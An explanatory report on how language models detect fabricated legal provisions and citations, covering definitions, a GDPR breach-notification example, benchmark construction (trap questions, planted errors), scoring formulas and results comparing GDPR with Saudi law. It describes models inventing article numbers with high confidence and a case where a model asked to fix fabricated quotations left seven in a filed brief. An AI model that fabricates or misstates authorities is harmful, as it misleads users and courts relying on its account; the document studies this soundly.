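# How well language models detect fabricated provisions and citations in regulatory questions, and why they differ

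## What does it mean to detect a fabricated provision?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from its training text. People ask these models regulatory questions, such as whether a company may send customer data abroad, what a lender must tell a borrower, or which rules cover a medical product. The answers usually cite some authority, often a provision, which is a numbered unit of a law or regulation such as an article or section. Some of these citations are fabricated, meaning that the provision does not exist or does not contain what the model attributes to it. Detection means judging that a given provision, citation or claim is fabricated or unsupported. This is a different task from answering a question, so researchers have to test it separately.

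Much of the research calls these errors "hallucinations", but researchers define the word differently. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) apply it to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in the prompt. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) apply it to any unqualified statement that a human expert judges incoherent, false or unverified. The difference matters whenever a legal rule changes. The EU's AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its duties on high-risk systems such as hiring software, but an amendment of July 2026 moved that date to December 2, 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A model that still gives the old date may be consistent with its training data, in which case Bang and colleagues would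 call the answer a factual error but not a hallucination. Norman and colleagues would call it a hallucination. The term "fabrication" covers this error because the model attributes outdated content to a real provision, leaving a compliance officer with the wrong date.

The best-known tally of AI fabrications is a database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It covers cases where AI produced fake citations or other invented material. The database held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from about 712 eleven months earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). More than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, and most of the rest involve people representing themselves (Hicks,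 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and does not think the total is large, all things considered. He may be right, but the database can only include errors that somebody noticed. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit said the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*), which are harder to notice than a nonexistent case. The tally is also a poor guide to errors about regulations, because an opponent and a judge read court filings, but nobody in those roles reads an internal compliance memo with a wrong article number.

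### One answer, taken apart

Suppose a model is asked about data breaches and answers that, under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company must report every personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. The GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation) is the EU's main law on personal data. The answer contains at least six claims that could be false.

A citation can name the wrong instrument, meaning the wrong law. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, in which Article 33 is titled *Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner*. The article number and the 72-hour deadline are the same as in the EU text, but the report goes to a different authority, so the EU text is the wrong source for a company in London.

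The article number is another such detail. The correct one is Article 33. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that Article 34 covers telling the affected people when the risk to them is high. A model that cites Article 34 instead of Article 33 is therefore citing a real provision about a closely related duty.

Detection also depends on which version of the rule is in force. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches. That proposal is not law. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament had yet to begin, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A model whose training data included news of the proposal could state 96 hours as the current rule. If the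 change passes, a model could instead state the old deadline as current.

A model can also cite the wrong level of law. The EU deadline is in the regulation itself, but Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law leaves its 72-hour deadline to implementing regulations, the more detailed rules made under a statute. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) asks which article of the Law sets the 72-hour deadline. This is a trap question, meaning that the correct answer is that no such provision exists. A model that names an article attributes a real deadline to the wrong document.

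The last two parts are the quotation, if the model offers one, and the proposition it draws from the source. The sample answer gets the proposition wrong. The official text of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), exempts breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The 72 hours run from when the company becomes aware of the breach, and they apply "where feasible"; a later report must give reasons for the delay. The word "every" is therefore false, but the error is easy to miss because everything else in the answer is correct.

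### Kinds of fabrication, from easiest to hardest to check

Checking whether a citation exists works better for court decisions than for regulations. A made-up case usually has a made-up name, so a search for it finds nothing. A regulation's articles, however, are numbered in a short sequence. The GDPR has 99 articles, so any whole number from 1 to 99 is a real article, and checking only that the article exists will miss almost every wrong citation. A legislature can also change an article's text without changing its number, whereas the text of a court opinion stays the same even if a later court overrules it. And because statutes delegate detail to lower-level rules, the right answer may be in a document the question doesn't mention.

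The table is ordered roughly by how much a checker must read and understand, from least to most. The invented case in the second row comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions.

| Kind of fabrication | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A number outside the law's range | Article 57 of the Saudi law, which has 43 articles | The table of contents |
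| An invented source | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* | A database of real sources |
| A real article on another subject | Article 20 of the GDPR for breach reporting; it covers data portability | The article |
| A false quotation | The words "every breach", in quotation marks, credited to Article 33 | The exact wording of the right version |
| A repealed or outdated rule | Article 32 of the Saudi law, which a later decree repealed | The amendment history and the relevant date |
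| The wrong level or status | A deadline from implementing regulations, credited to the statute | An understanding of how the documents relate |
| An overstated proposition | 72 hours for every breach, with no exceptions | A close reading of the conditions |
| A real rule that does not govern the case | A 30-day appeal deadline where a neighboring rule gives 60 | The facts, and the provisions nearby |

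Software can handle the top rows. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs a lookup service that checks case citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. Hicks, who writes for the project, notes that the service does not check whether a case supports the point, which requires reading the case carefully. In an analysis of incidents up to mid-December 2025, Social Science Space found that fabricated citations were the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. That ranking probably depends partly on how easy each type is to catch.

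### The legal-warrant proposal

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue that evaluators have been measuring the wrong thing. They would judge the relation between a claim and the authority behind it, which they call warrant. They write it as W(c, a, k), where c is the claim, a is the authority, and k is the legal context, including the jurisdiction, the date, the type of court and the stage of the case. The relation holds only if all of these are true:

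- the authority exists;
- it applies in the relevant jurisdiction and situation;
- it is current on the date in question;
- it has the legal status that the system gives it, so that an agency's FAQ page does not pass for binding law;
- it supports the claim.

In the main example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time limit for an appeal is 30 days. A model says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and sets a 30-day limit for appeals, but the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who believed the model on day 40 would give up an appeal they could still file. The answer passes checks of whether the rule exists, whether it is relevant to the topic, and whether it supports the sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days." It fails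 only a check of whether the rule governs this user's case.

The proposal adds that last check. A new court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) already requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", but the answer about the 30 days would arguably satisfy even that. Taranukhin and Shwartz also replace the yes-or-no verdict with seven labels: direct support, inferential support, partial support, contradiction, no address (the source is on topic but doesn't cover the point), out of scope, and unsettled. The claim about "every breach" would be labeled partial support, because the duty in Article 33 is narrower. A separate score covers the choice of response. A system can answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct a false premise or abstain, and it loses credit for refusing everything when the law supports a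 useful partial answer.

The evidence so far is thin. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and three answers to each by hand, without using a model, and drew 42 pairs of claim and authority from the 18 answers. They deliberately had the default answers all cite real, relevant sources. The pilot therefore shows that an answer can pass the simple checks and fail on warrant, but not how often real models do this. The two researchers accept that, and add that their program becomes less urgent if warrant scores rarely change the verdict on a system. Another objection is the expert time required, which they estimate at 125 to 250 hours for a first test of 250 prompts. Lawyers will also disagree about some labels, which is why "unsettled" is one of them. For regulations, the case for the proposal looks strong even without field data, because existence checks catch so little there.

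### Three tasks and three test conditions

A model can encounter a fabricated provision in three tasks. The first is answering a question, such as which article sets the deadline for reporting a breach, where the model has to supply the citation. The second is detecting an error in someone else's text, such as a memo that wrongly attributes the deadline to Article 34, where the model has to object to a citation already there. A false-premise question tests the same skill less openly, because the user asks what Article 34 requires in a report to the regulator without inviting a correction. The third is doubting its own answer, where the model has to flag a citation it has just produced, and whatever gap or confusion caused the error may still be there when it checks.

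Users sometimes confuse these tasks and take a model's ability to write a convincing text as a sign that it has checked one, as happened in two court cases. When the court and the opposing side challenged the citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. In a 2026 case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft brief, and the lawyer asked Anthropic's model Claude to correct them and filed the result unread. The filed brief still had seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). These two cases don't establish an error rate.

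Researchers run each task under one of three conditions, and a wrong verdict can have different causes in each. In a closed-book test, the model can use only what it retained from training. If it accepts Article 34 as the source of the deadline, it may never have learned the right number, or it may have learned it and gone along with the user anyway. In a source-supplied test, the model also gets the legal text and must judge whether it supports the claim. If the model accepts "every breach" here, not knowing Article 33 can't explain the error, because the supplied text contains the exception. But that text may be out of date or omit a definition or exception found elsewhere, and the model may have no way to tell. In a tool-using test, the model can search databases or the web before it judges. Searching can fill gaps in what it learned, but the model may search for the wrong thing, open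 an old version, or misread the right one.

### Knowledge, calibration and abstention

Knowledge here means what the model can correctly recall about the law, such as that Article 33 covers reports to the regulator or that the Saudi statute leaves its deadline to other rules. Calibration is the match between the model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model attaches 90% confidence to each of 100 citations, about 90 of them will be correct. Two models that know equally little about Saudi law can differ in calibration. One might report low confidence whenever the subject came up, so a user would at least know to look the rule up, while the other might sound certain every time. Good calibration on average is also not enough to identify the bad citations. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its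 confidence doesn't show which 40% of its answers are wrong.

Abstention means declining to give a citation, either by admitting uncertainty or by saying that no provision applies. Bang and colleagues observe that it prevents fabrications without adding any knowledge, so a model that abstained constantly would seem safe but be useless. For the same reason, an evaluation of a detector needs to count the genuine citations it wrongly flags as well as the fabrications it catches. A model only has to recognize the limits of its own knowledge to say "I am not sure which article sets this deadline", but it has to be right about the whole law to say "no article of this law sets that deadline".

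## How are tests of detection built and scored?

To score a checker, researchers need items whose right answer they already know. Real errors are hard to use for this because they are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are expensive to label, according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which presents a general benchmark for detecting hallucinations. Most test builders therefore create the errors themselves, and how they do so determines what the test can measure.

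### Questions with no valid answer

Alrajeh wrote 18 trap questions for the GDPR and 18 for the Saudi data protection law. Each includes a claim that a user might plausibly believe. Some contain an invented number, such as a fixed compensation of 500 euros or a five-year cap on keeping data. Others overstate a real duty, for example by stating that every company must appoint a data protection officer. A third group applies a right from one law to the other. The GDPR gives people a right to data portability but the Saudi law does not, so there is no Saudi article to cite. Confirming that no article answers a trap question is the hard part of writing one, because it requires checking the whole law and its amendments.

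To write false-premise questions, Alrajeh paired a real article with another article's subject, as in "Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern breach notification?" Each law has nine of these, plus nine questions in which the pairing is correct. Without the correct pairings, a model that answered no every time would get a perfect score. Each law also has 24 ordinary questions, which catch a model that does well on the traps by always abstaining.

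Both kinds of question measure whether a model answering from memory accepts a false assumption, but they don't show why a model avoids that error. Alrajeh counts any abstention on a trap as correct, so a model that has no information about Saudi law gets the same mark as one that can identify the article as nonexistent. The questions also test only article numbers, so a model could name the right article and still misstate what the article requires.

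### A genuine text with one planted error

Planting an error in a real document comes closer to the job of checking a colleague's memo. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, started with 245 briefs filed in US federal appeals courts from 2012 to 2021, early enough that AI is unlikely to have written them. They cut the briefs into excerpts, sampled 1,000, and used 500 with planted errors and 500 without. They made five kinds of error:

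- for a nonexistent case, they combined a made-up series of law reports with a random volume and page;
- for a mismatched case, they swapped in the name or the reference number of another real case;
- for a wrong page, they moved the page reference to an earlier page of the same opinion;
- for a misquotation, they replaced one or two words with synonyms;
- for a misrepresentation, they had a language model change what the case decided.

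When the test's builders invented or mismatched a case, they changed every mention of it in the brief so that a checker could not find the error by comparing mentions.

With this method, researchers know where each error is and what kind it is, so they can see which kinds a checker misses. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), built from 1,000 US court cases, also includes paragraphs with citation errors to find and correct.

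Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. One of the nonexistent citations is to "Cal. Rptr. 4th", a series that does not exist, so a model that can recognize the real series can reject it without looking anything up. ChatGPT's own errors can be subtler. In the same study, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give the example of a citation to 995 F.2d 348, a real volume and page that belong to a different case. One checker also found more than ten citation mistakes by the original lawyers in the untouched text. A scorer who didn't know about these mistakes would count the correct flags as false alarms.

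### A claim paired with a source

In the third kind of item, the checker gets the legal text along with the claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) uses 85 decisions of New York's highest court. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short explanation, in parentheses, of what the court held. Demir and Canbaz had a language model write 849 explanations that the decisions support, and then distort them. To make a refuted claim, the model might reverse the outcome, credit the majority's holding to a dissent, or change "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". To make a not-found claim, it added something that isn't in the decision, such as a plausible precedent or the length of a criminal sentence. Of the 3,396 claims in the finished set, half are refuted, about a quarter are supported, and about a quarter are not found.

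The same labels work for Article 33 of the GDPR:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| A company need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | Supported |
| A company must report every breach | Refuted |
| A company must tell the affected people when the risk to them is high | Not found |

The last claim is true, but the rule is in Article 34. This kind of item measures whether one text supports one claim, and a model that answers from its general knowledge of the law will get it wrong. The item can't show whether the model would have found the right text by itself. The three labels are also coarser than the seven that Taranukhin and Shwartz propose, under which the claim about "every breach" would be partially supported. Demir and Canbaz also used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to help build the test and then tested it along with other models, which may have favored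 it.

### The scoring formulas

A checker's verdicts fall into four groups. True positives (TP) are fabrications it flags, and false negatives (FN) are fabrications it misses. False positives (FP) are genuine items it flags, and true negatives (TN) are genuine items it accepts.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) |
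| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) |
| False entailment rate | Refuted or not-found claims that the model calls supported / all refuted or not-found claims |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. It leaves out true negatives, so correctly accepting a genuine citation does not raise a checker's score.

The false entailment rate is used in tests that pair a claim with a source. If "refuted" and "not found" both count as flags, it equals 1 minus recall. Labeling a refuted claim "not found" is an error, but it doesn't raise the rate because the model hasn't accepted the claim. Demir and Canbaz also calculate the rate separately for refuted and not-found claims, which is useful because the overall rate depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a model accepts 1% of refuted claims and 10% of not-found claims. In a test with two refuted claims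 for every not-found claim, as in theirs, the overall rate is 4%. With the proportions reversed, it is 7%.

A single score can also hide opposite patterns of error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared pplx, a cheap model that returns only a verdict and a probability, with the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol on spotting statements that a supplied, non-legal source did not support. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, which is the average of recall and the share of supported statements accepted. But pplx missed 31.5% of the unsupported statements and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the supported ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. A law firm that checks every flag by hand might prefer gpt-6-sol, but someone with little time to check would probably be better off with pplx.

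### The same checker at two error rates

Precision depends on how common fabrications are, as well as on the checker. If r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of citations that are false, then:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The following illustrative calculation assumes that a checker with 85% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate reviews two sets of 10,000 citations with different error rates.

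| | 24.6% false | 6.57% false |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 2,460 | 657 |
| Fabrications flagged | 2,091 | 558 |
| Genuine citations | 7,540 | 9,343 |
| Genuine citations flagged | 754 | 934 |
| Precision | 73.5% | 37.4% |

At the higher rate of fabrication, about 74% of the checker's flags are correct. At the lower rate, only about 37% are, so most flags are false alarms even though the checker has not changed. Its F1 score falls from 79% to 52%. F1 scores are therefore not comparable between tests with different shares of fabrications.

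Both error rates come from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson. In their test set, 1,107 of 4,499 citations (24.6%) are false, a share that reflects how they built the set. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to draft legal documents, 6.57% of the citations it produced were to nonexistent or misnamed cases. That figure excludes misquotations and misrepresentations, so the full error rate in those drafts was probably higher.

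When fabrications are even rarer, every citation flagged can be a false alarm, as happened in an audit of academic references. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any publication. In November, İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrected this to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012. None of the 939 citations flagged in the first audit matched a fabricated reference. Much of the error came from software that garbled references when reading PDF files. The software also failed to read any citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

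### When style gives the answer away

A checker can pass a badly built test without any knowledge of the subject. In MedHallu, an older medical benchmark, people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the false ones. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple classifiers on it that did not check any facts. One was trained on features such as sentence length and punctuation, and the other on words and word pairs. Their balanced accuracy was 80.4% and 88.1% respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

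Kwok and colleagues built MedFabric to remove this shortcut. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the human answers in its own style and then plant one small factual error in a copy, for example by changing patients "with" head injuries to patients "without" them. This produced 646 pairs of nearly identical answers, on which the two classifiers scored 41.7% and 31.0%. The scores probably fell below 50% because a classifier that has seen one answer of a pair in training gives the other the same label.

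Among detectors given no supporting passage, GPT-4o did best on MedFabric, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers) of 60.2%. The missing style clues aren't the only reason for that low score, because Kwok and colleagues also made the test hard on purpose by keeping only errors that had already fooled a language model. GPT-4o scored only 64.3% on MedHallu, where the clues were present. The clues seem to help mainly detectors trained on many labeled examples, which can learn what a false answer looks like, whereas GPT-4o was given only five.

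The labels are also imperfect. Three annotators with biomedical training reviewed 120 of the pairs. The researchers settled disagreements by checking the full sources, and found a factual error in 85.8% of the sampled fabrications. Most of the rest added a claim that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. When the annotators tried to pick the false answer using only a retrieved snippet, they scored 53.3%, partly because the snippet often lacked the fact they needed.

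Detectors that rely on style can also raise false alarms. *Lost in Speech* (2026) reports that rewriting truthful Russian articles without changing any facts raised one trained detector's flag rate from 35.2% to 100%. Another detector flagged 58.6% of the rewritten articles. Legal tests may have the same weakness. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test set includes 300 statements of case holdings written by language models, 258 of them false. A detector trained on that set could do well on those items by flagging anything in that format.

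### Whether planted errors stand in for natural ones

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) object to tests built from errors a model was asked to make, because these differ from the errors users encounter. They also criticize tests that collect a model's spontaneous errors on ready-made questions, because real users' questions are messier and more varied. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, uses 400 real conversations from 2023 on general rather than legal topics, each with two questions and two answers. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%).

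The best of six openly available models reached an F1 of 63.9% when judging one answer at a time. Flagging every answer would have scored about 48%. This is a poor result, but it doesn't show that natural errors are harder to detect than requested ones, because Ren and colleagues did not run the same models on requested errors. The annotators also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be debatable.

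Other evidence is mixed. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, warns that success on artificial errors does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. Liu, Xue and colleagues found that pplx was 17.9 points better at spotting invented facts than contradicted ones in a dataset where GPT-4o had planted the errors. The gap disappeared in a dataset of natural errors, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, so the planted errors may not fully explain the change.

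The best evidence for using planted errors comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), which studied reviews of scientific papers. A detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 real reviews. It also had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, or roughly 250 wrong flags, which gives a precision of about 7%. None of these comparisons uses legal text. For now, planted errors seem useful for identifying which kinds of fabrication a checker misses, but predicting how it will perform in practice requires a sample of real errors.

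### Graders that cannot look anything up

When answers are too varied for a simple program to score, researchers often have another language model grade them, but fabricated citations can fool the grader too. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models would go along with false statements about general knowledge and science that had made-up citations attached. The grader was GPT-4.1, without internet access. One tested model wrote that *The Wall Street Journal* reports that the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, play only in California. The newspaper had published no such article. The grader passed the answer on the grounds that the team's home games are in California, missing both the fake citation and the team's away games.

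Mao and colleagues told the grader to judge the claim when it could not verify the citation, so the test could not reliably count fabricated sources. They name the grader, which was right 75.2% of the time on a separate benchmark, as the study's main limitation. They also found that randomly chosen citations caused more hallucinations than citations matched to the topic. Some of that difference could come from the grader, because it was more likely to reject implausible sources and random sources are more often implausible.

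Alrajeh avoids this problem by having software compare the article number in each answer with a reference list. That works well for checking article numbers, but not for judging whether a paragraph of advice overstates a duty.

### Forced choices, old answers and small samples

When a test requires a yes or no, guesses are scored as judgments. In tests by Kwok and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 91.3% on MedFabric with the correct passage but 47.2% with a wrong one, which was worse than with no passage. They then mixed correct and wrong passages equally and made a detector answer every case, and it scored 61.0%. When they added a rule that set a case aside if the question and the passage had little wording in common, the score rose to 74.2% on the half of the cases that remained. The detector had not improved, and somebody would still have to check the other half, so a score with abstention means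 little without the share of cases answered. Alrajeh's prompts offer "no such article" or "unsure" on every question, so a model never has to invent a number to complete the form.

Reference answers also go out of date. A question about the subject of Article 32 of the Saudi law had an answer until a royal decree repealed the article, and a model that relies on the article now would be wrong. A test from June 2026 on the EU's AI Act would mark the current start date of the high-risk duties wrong. Test builders can reduce the problem by putting a date in each question and rechecking the answers after every amendment.

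The answers also need someone who knows the field. Norman and colleagues argue that experts should help write the questions from the start. They say they learned this from difficulties in preparing 64 questions on voting and medicine. In Alrajeh's benchmark, one researcher with expertise in Gulf data protection law verified all 120 answers, and Alrajeh lists reliance on a single person as a limitation.

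Many of the most interesting results come from very few responses. Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 55 of 240 planned responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose measured accuracy was 71% (95% confidence interval 58% to 84%). The highest fabrication rate in the study, 66.7%, represents six of nine responses, and a standard interval for that rate is about 35% to 88%. For the repealed article, models fabricated content in two of four responses, which is consistent with almost any underlying rate.

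Gemini fabricated no GDPR citations, and the study reports an interval of 0% to 0%, which makes the result look much more certain than it is. Alrajeh calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed answers. If those answers include no fabrications, neither will any of the new samples. Gemini gave just under 30 answers about the GDPR, and a model that fabricated 10% of the time would have about a one-in-20 chance of producing none in a sample of that size.

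## How well do models spot fabricated provisions from memory?

How well models spot fabricated provisions from memory depends heavily on which law the question is about, judging by Alrajeh's comparison of the GDPR with the Saudi data protection law. In July 2026, Alrajeh put 120 questions, 60 on each law, to three models in both Arabic and English. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They had to answer from memory but could always abstain.

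| Model | Responses | Right article, GDPR | Right article, Saudi law | All questions, GDPR | All questions, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 100% | 13% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 94% | 7% | 91% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 100% | 40% | 93% | 46% |

The "right article" columns cover the ordinary questions, which ask what article governs a subject. On the Saudi versions, the models cited a wrong article 60% to 77% of the time, so they mostly guessed when they could have said they were unsure. They also reported high confidence in most of their fabrications.

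Accuracy differed much more between the two laws than between the three models. Each model's accuracy on all questions was 47 to 60 points lower for the Saudi law than for the GDPR. The best and worst models were 4 points apart on the GDPR and 17 points apart on the Saudi law, though the 17-point gap depends on fewer than 30 responses from Gemini.

The language of the question made little difference. Nemotron and Gemini did somewhat better in English, and GPT-OSS did somewhat better in Arabic. On trap questions, the models fabricated a citation in 30.0% of English responses and 31.0% of Arabic ones. Alrajeh concludes that the models saw far more training text about the GDPR. That is plausible, but the two laws also differ in age and structure, and comparing only two laws can't separate these causes.

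### Traps and false premises

The models also detected GDPR traps more often than Saudi ones. They correctly abstained in 89.3% of their responses to GDPR traps (about 50 of 56) and 50.0% of their responses to Saudi traps (about 31 of 62). Across both laws, the three models' abstention rates on traps ranged only from 65% to 72%.

Frequent abstention can raise a model's score on traps, but it doesn't fully explain the Saudi result. The models named an article in 48.4% of their responses to Saudi traps, while on ordinary Saudi questions each named one, right or wrong, at least two-thirds of the time. They therefore abstained more when there was no answer to find. The wording of the traps may have helped, since a question stating that every company must appoint a data protection officer "without exception" might lead a model to abstain even if it has learned little about the law.

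On the yes-or-no questions, the models rejected 63.5% of the false pairings of an article with a subject and confirmed 57.7% of the true ones. There were only 52 responses to false pairings, so the difference amounts to about three responses and is weak evidence of the partial knowledge Alrajeh infers from it. The models confirmed 19.2% of the false pairings, which is better evidence, because a model that knew nothing would confirm true and false pairings equally often. The Saudi law probably accounts for most of the errors here too, because the models made fewer than 20 errors of any kind on the GDPR.

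Saudi traps about deadlines that appear only in the implementing regulations, such as the 72 hours for reporting a breach, drew fabrications in six of nine responses. Partial knowledge may make these traps harder. A model that has learned the deadline may be more likely to invent an article that sets it, especially because Article 33 of the GDPR sets the same 72 hours, while a model without that knowledge might answer that it is unsure.

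The other trap concerns Article 32, which has been repealed. A model that never learned of the repeal could fail by accurately remembering the original law. Two of the four responses were wrong, but the published results don't show whether they described the old text or made something up. Alrajeh suggests from these two traps that current models are "systematically blind to normative hierarchy and currency". The 13 responses are limited evidence for such a broad claim, although both mistakes could plausibly occur in other countries that amend their laws often or leave the details to regulators.

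### Which wrong articles the models chose

Of the 90 fabricated citations in the study, 82 were to the Saudi law. On questions that had an answer, the wrong citations were most often off by one article, and 40% were within three articles of the right one. A randomly chosen wrong article would be that close at most about 14% of the time. The models seem to have learned roughly where the law covers a subject, but not the exact article number.

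They also wrongly cited a few articles repeatedly, including Article 13, on the duty to inform people (12 times), and Article 7, on making a service conditional on consent (10 times). These 22 citations make up about a quarter of the Saudi fabrications, and some of them were answers to traps.

The models didn't borrow article numbers from the GDPR in any of the 15 responses where they could have. For example, none cited Article 20 for a Saudi right to data portability. Their fabrications stayed within the Saudi law's own numbering, which makes them harder for a reader to notice.

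Alrajeh proposes that software check every cited article against the official text before showing the answer, and expects this to flag nearly all such fabrications. That seems too optimistic, because a compliance team's software would not have the benchmark's list of correct answers. It could show the title of Article 13 next to the answer, but somebody would still have to notice that the article covers a different subject.

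Alrajeh also collected only 372 of 720 planned responses. The order of the questions was random, so the missing responses shouldn't favor either law, but they leave small groups to compare. Many responses come from the same question, asked of several models in two languages. For example, the 52 responses to false pairings come from only 18 questions.

The models are also well behind the best available in late 2026, and Alrajeh turned off Gemini's ability to reason before answering. Newer commercial models may do much better. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark on Thai law, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of the sections they cited from memory. But that figure excludes real sections cited for the wrong subject, which made up most of the Saudi errors.

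### Other tests of legal and regulatory knowledge

Models may also miss a nonexistent rule because they prefer any concrete answer to "none of these". *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions covering ten areas of law, including tax and data protection. The benchmark mainly measures how well models answer legal questions, but the correct option in some of its multiple-choice questions is "none" or "both". All 15 models missed a question about the composition of Congress where the answer was "none". Manrique and colleagues list this preference for concrete answers as a recurring pattern among the hardest questions, though only a few questions show it.

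The same study's results are a reason not to treat agreement between models as a check. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If three models all name the same Colombian article, they may all be making the same mistake.

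Several benchmarks on regulation include parts of a detection test but measure something else. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) compares assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act. It doesn't score hallucinations directly, because a grader has trouble telling whether unexpected information is false or just less relevant. It scores conciseness instead, on the reasoning that extra material gives a model more chances to make something up. The more concise systems tended to be more correct (a correlation of 0.5), but conciseness is a weak proxy for detection because an answer can cite the wrong article number without being any longer.

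In finance, *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) uses official questions and answers from the EU's banking and securities regulators. It scores models' answers on accuracy, completeness, relevance, and citation quality. It also creates worse versions of answers, as examples of what a model should avoid, by swapping in another article or law or adding invented material. Asking models to find these changes would be a useful detection test.

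GroundTruth's *BFSI-Bench* (2026) covers banking, securities and insurance rules in India. Of its 190 questions, 71 test whether a model wrongly assumes that US or EU law applies, and 18 test whether it uses the current limit. Confusing one country's law with another's and relying on an old version were also among the errors that made the Saudi questions hard, but *BFSI-Bench* tests whether the model avoids them in its own answers.

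*FDARxBench* (2026) includes questions that a drug's label can't answer. Its developers insert something absent from the label into each one, confirm its absence with a keyword search of the full text, and have a language model vary the wording. The correct response is to decline or to say that the label has no such information. Confirming that something is missing is much easier for a single label than for a law whose details may be in other documents.

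### Terms that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a much larger test, shows how the form of a question affects detection. Jung and Gonen created 62,411 names for things that don't exist and tested 23 models, mostly on smaller subsets. They made fake terms by replacing half the words in a real term with words from other terms or blends of two words, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They named fake events and works by attaching a common phrase, such as "Battle for", to an unrelated name. They then searched 3.4 billion documents and discarded every name that appeared in them.

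For each name, Jung and Gonen asked whether the thing exists, and also asked questions that assume it does, about its meaning, date and place. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model did not abstain. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the responses, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 120.

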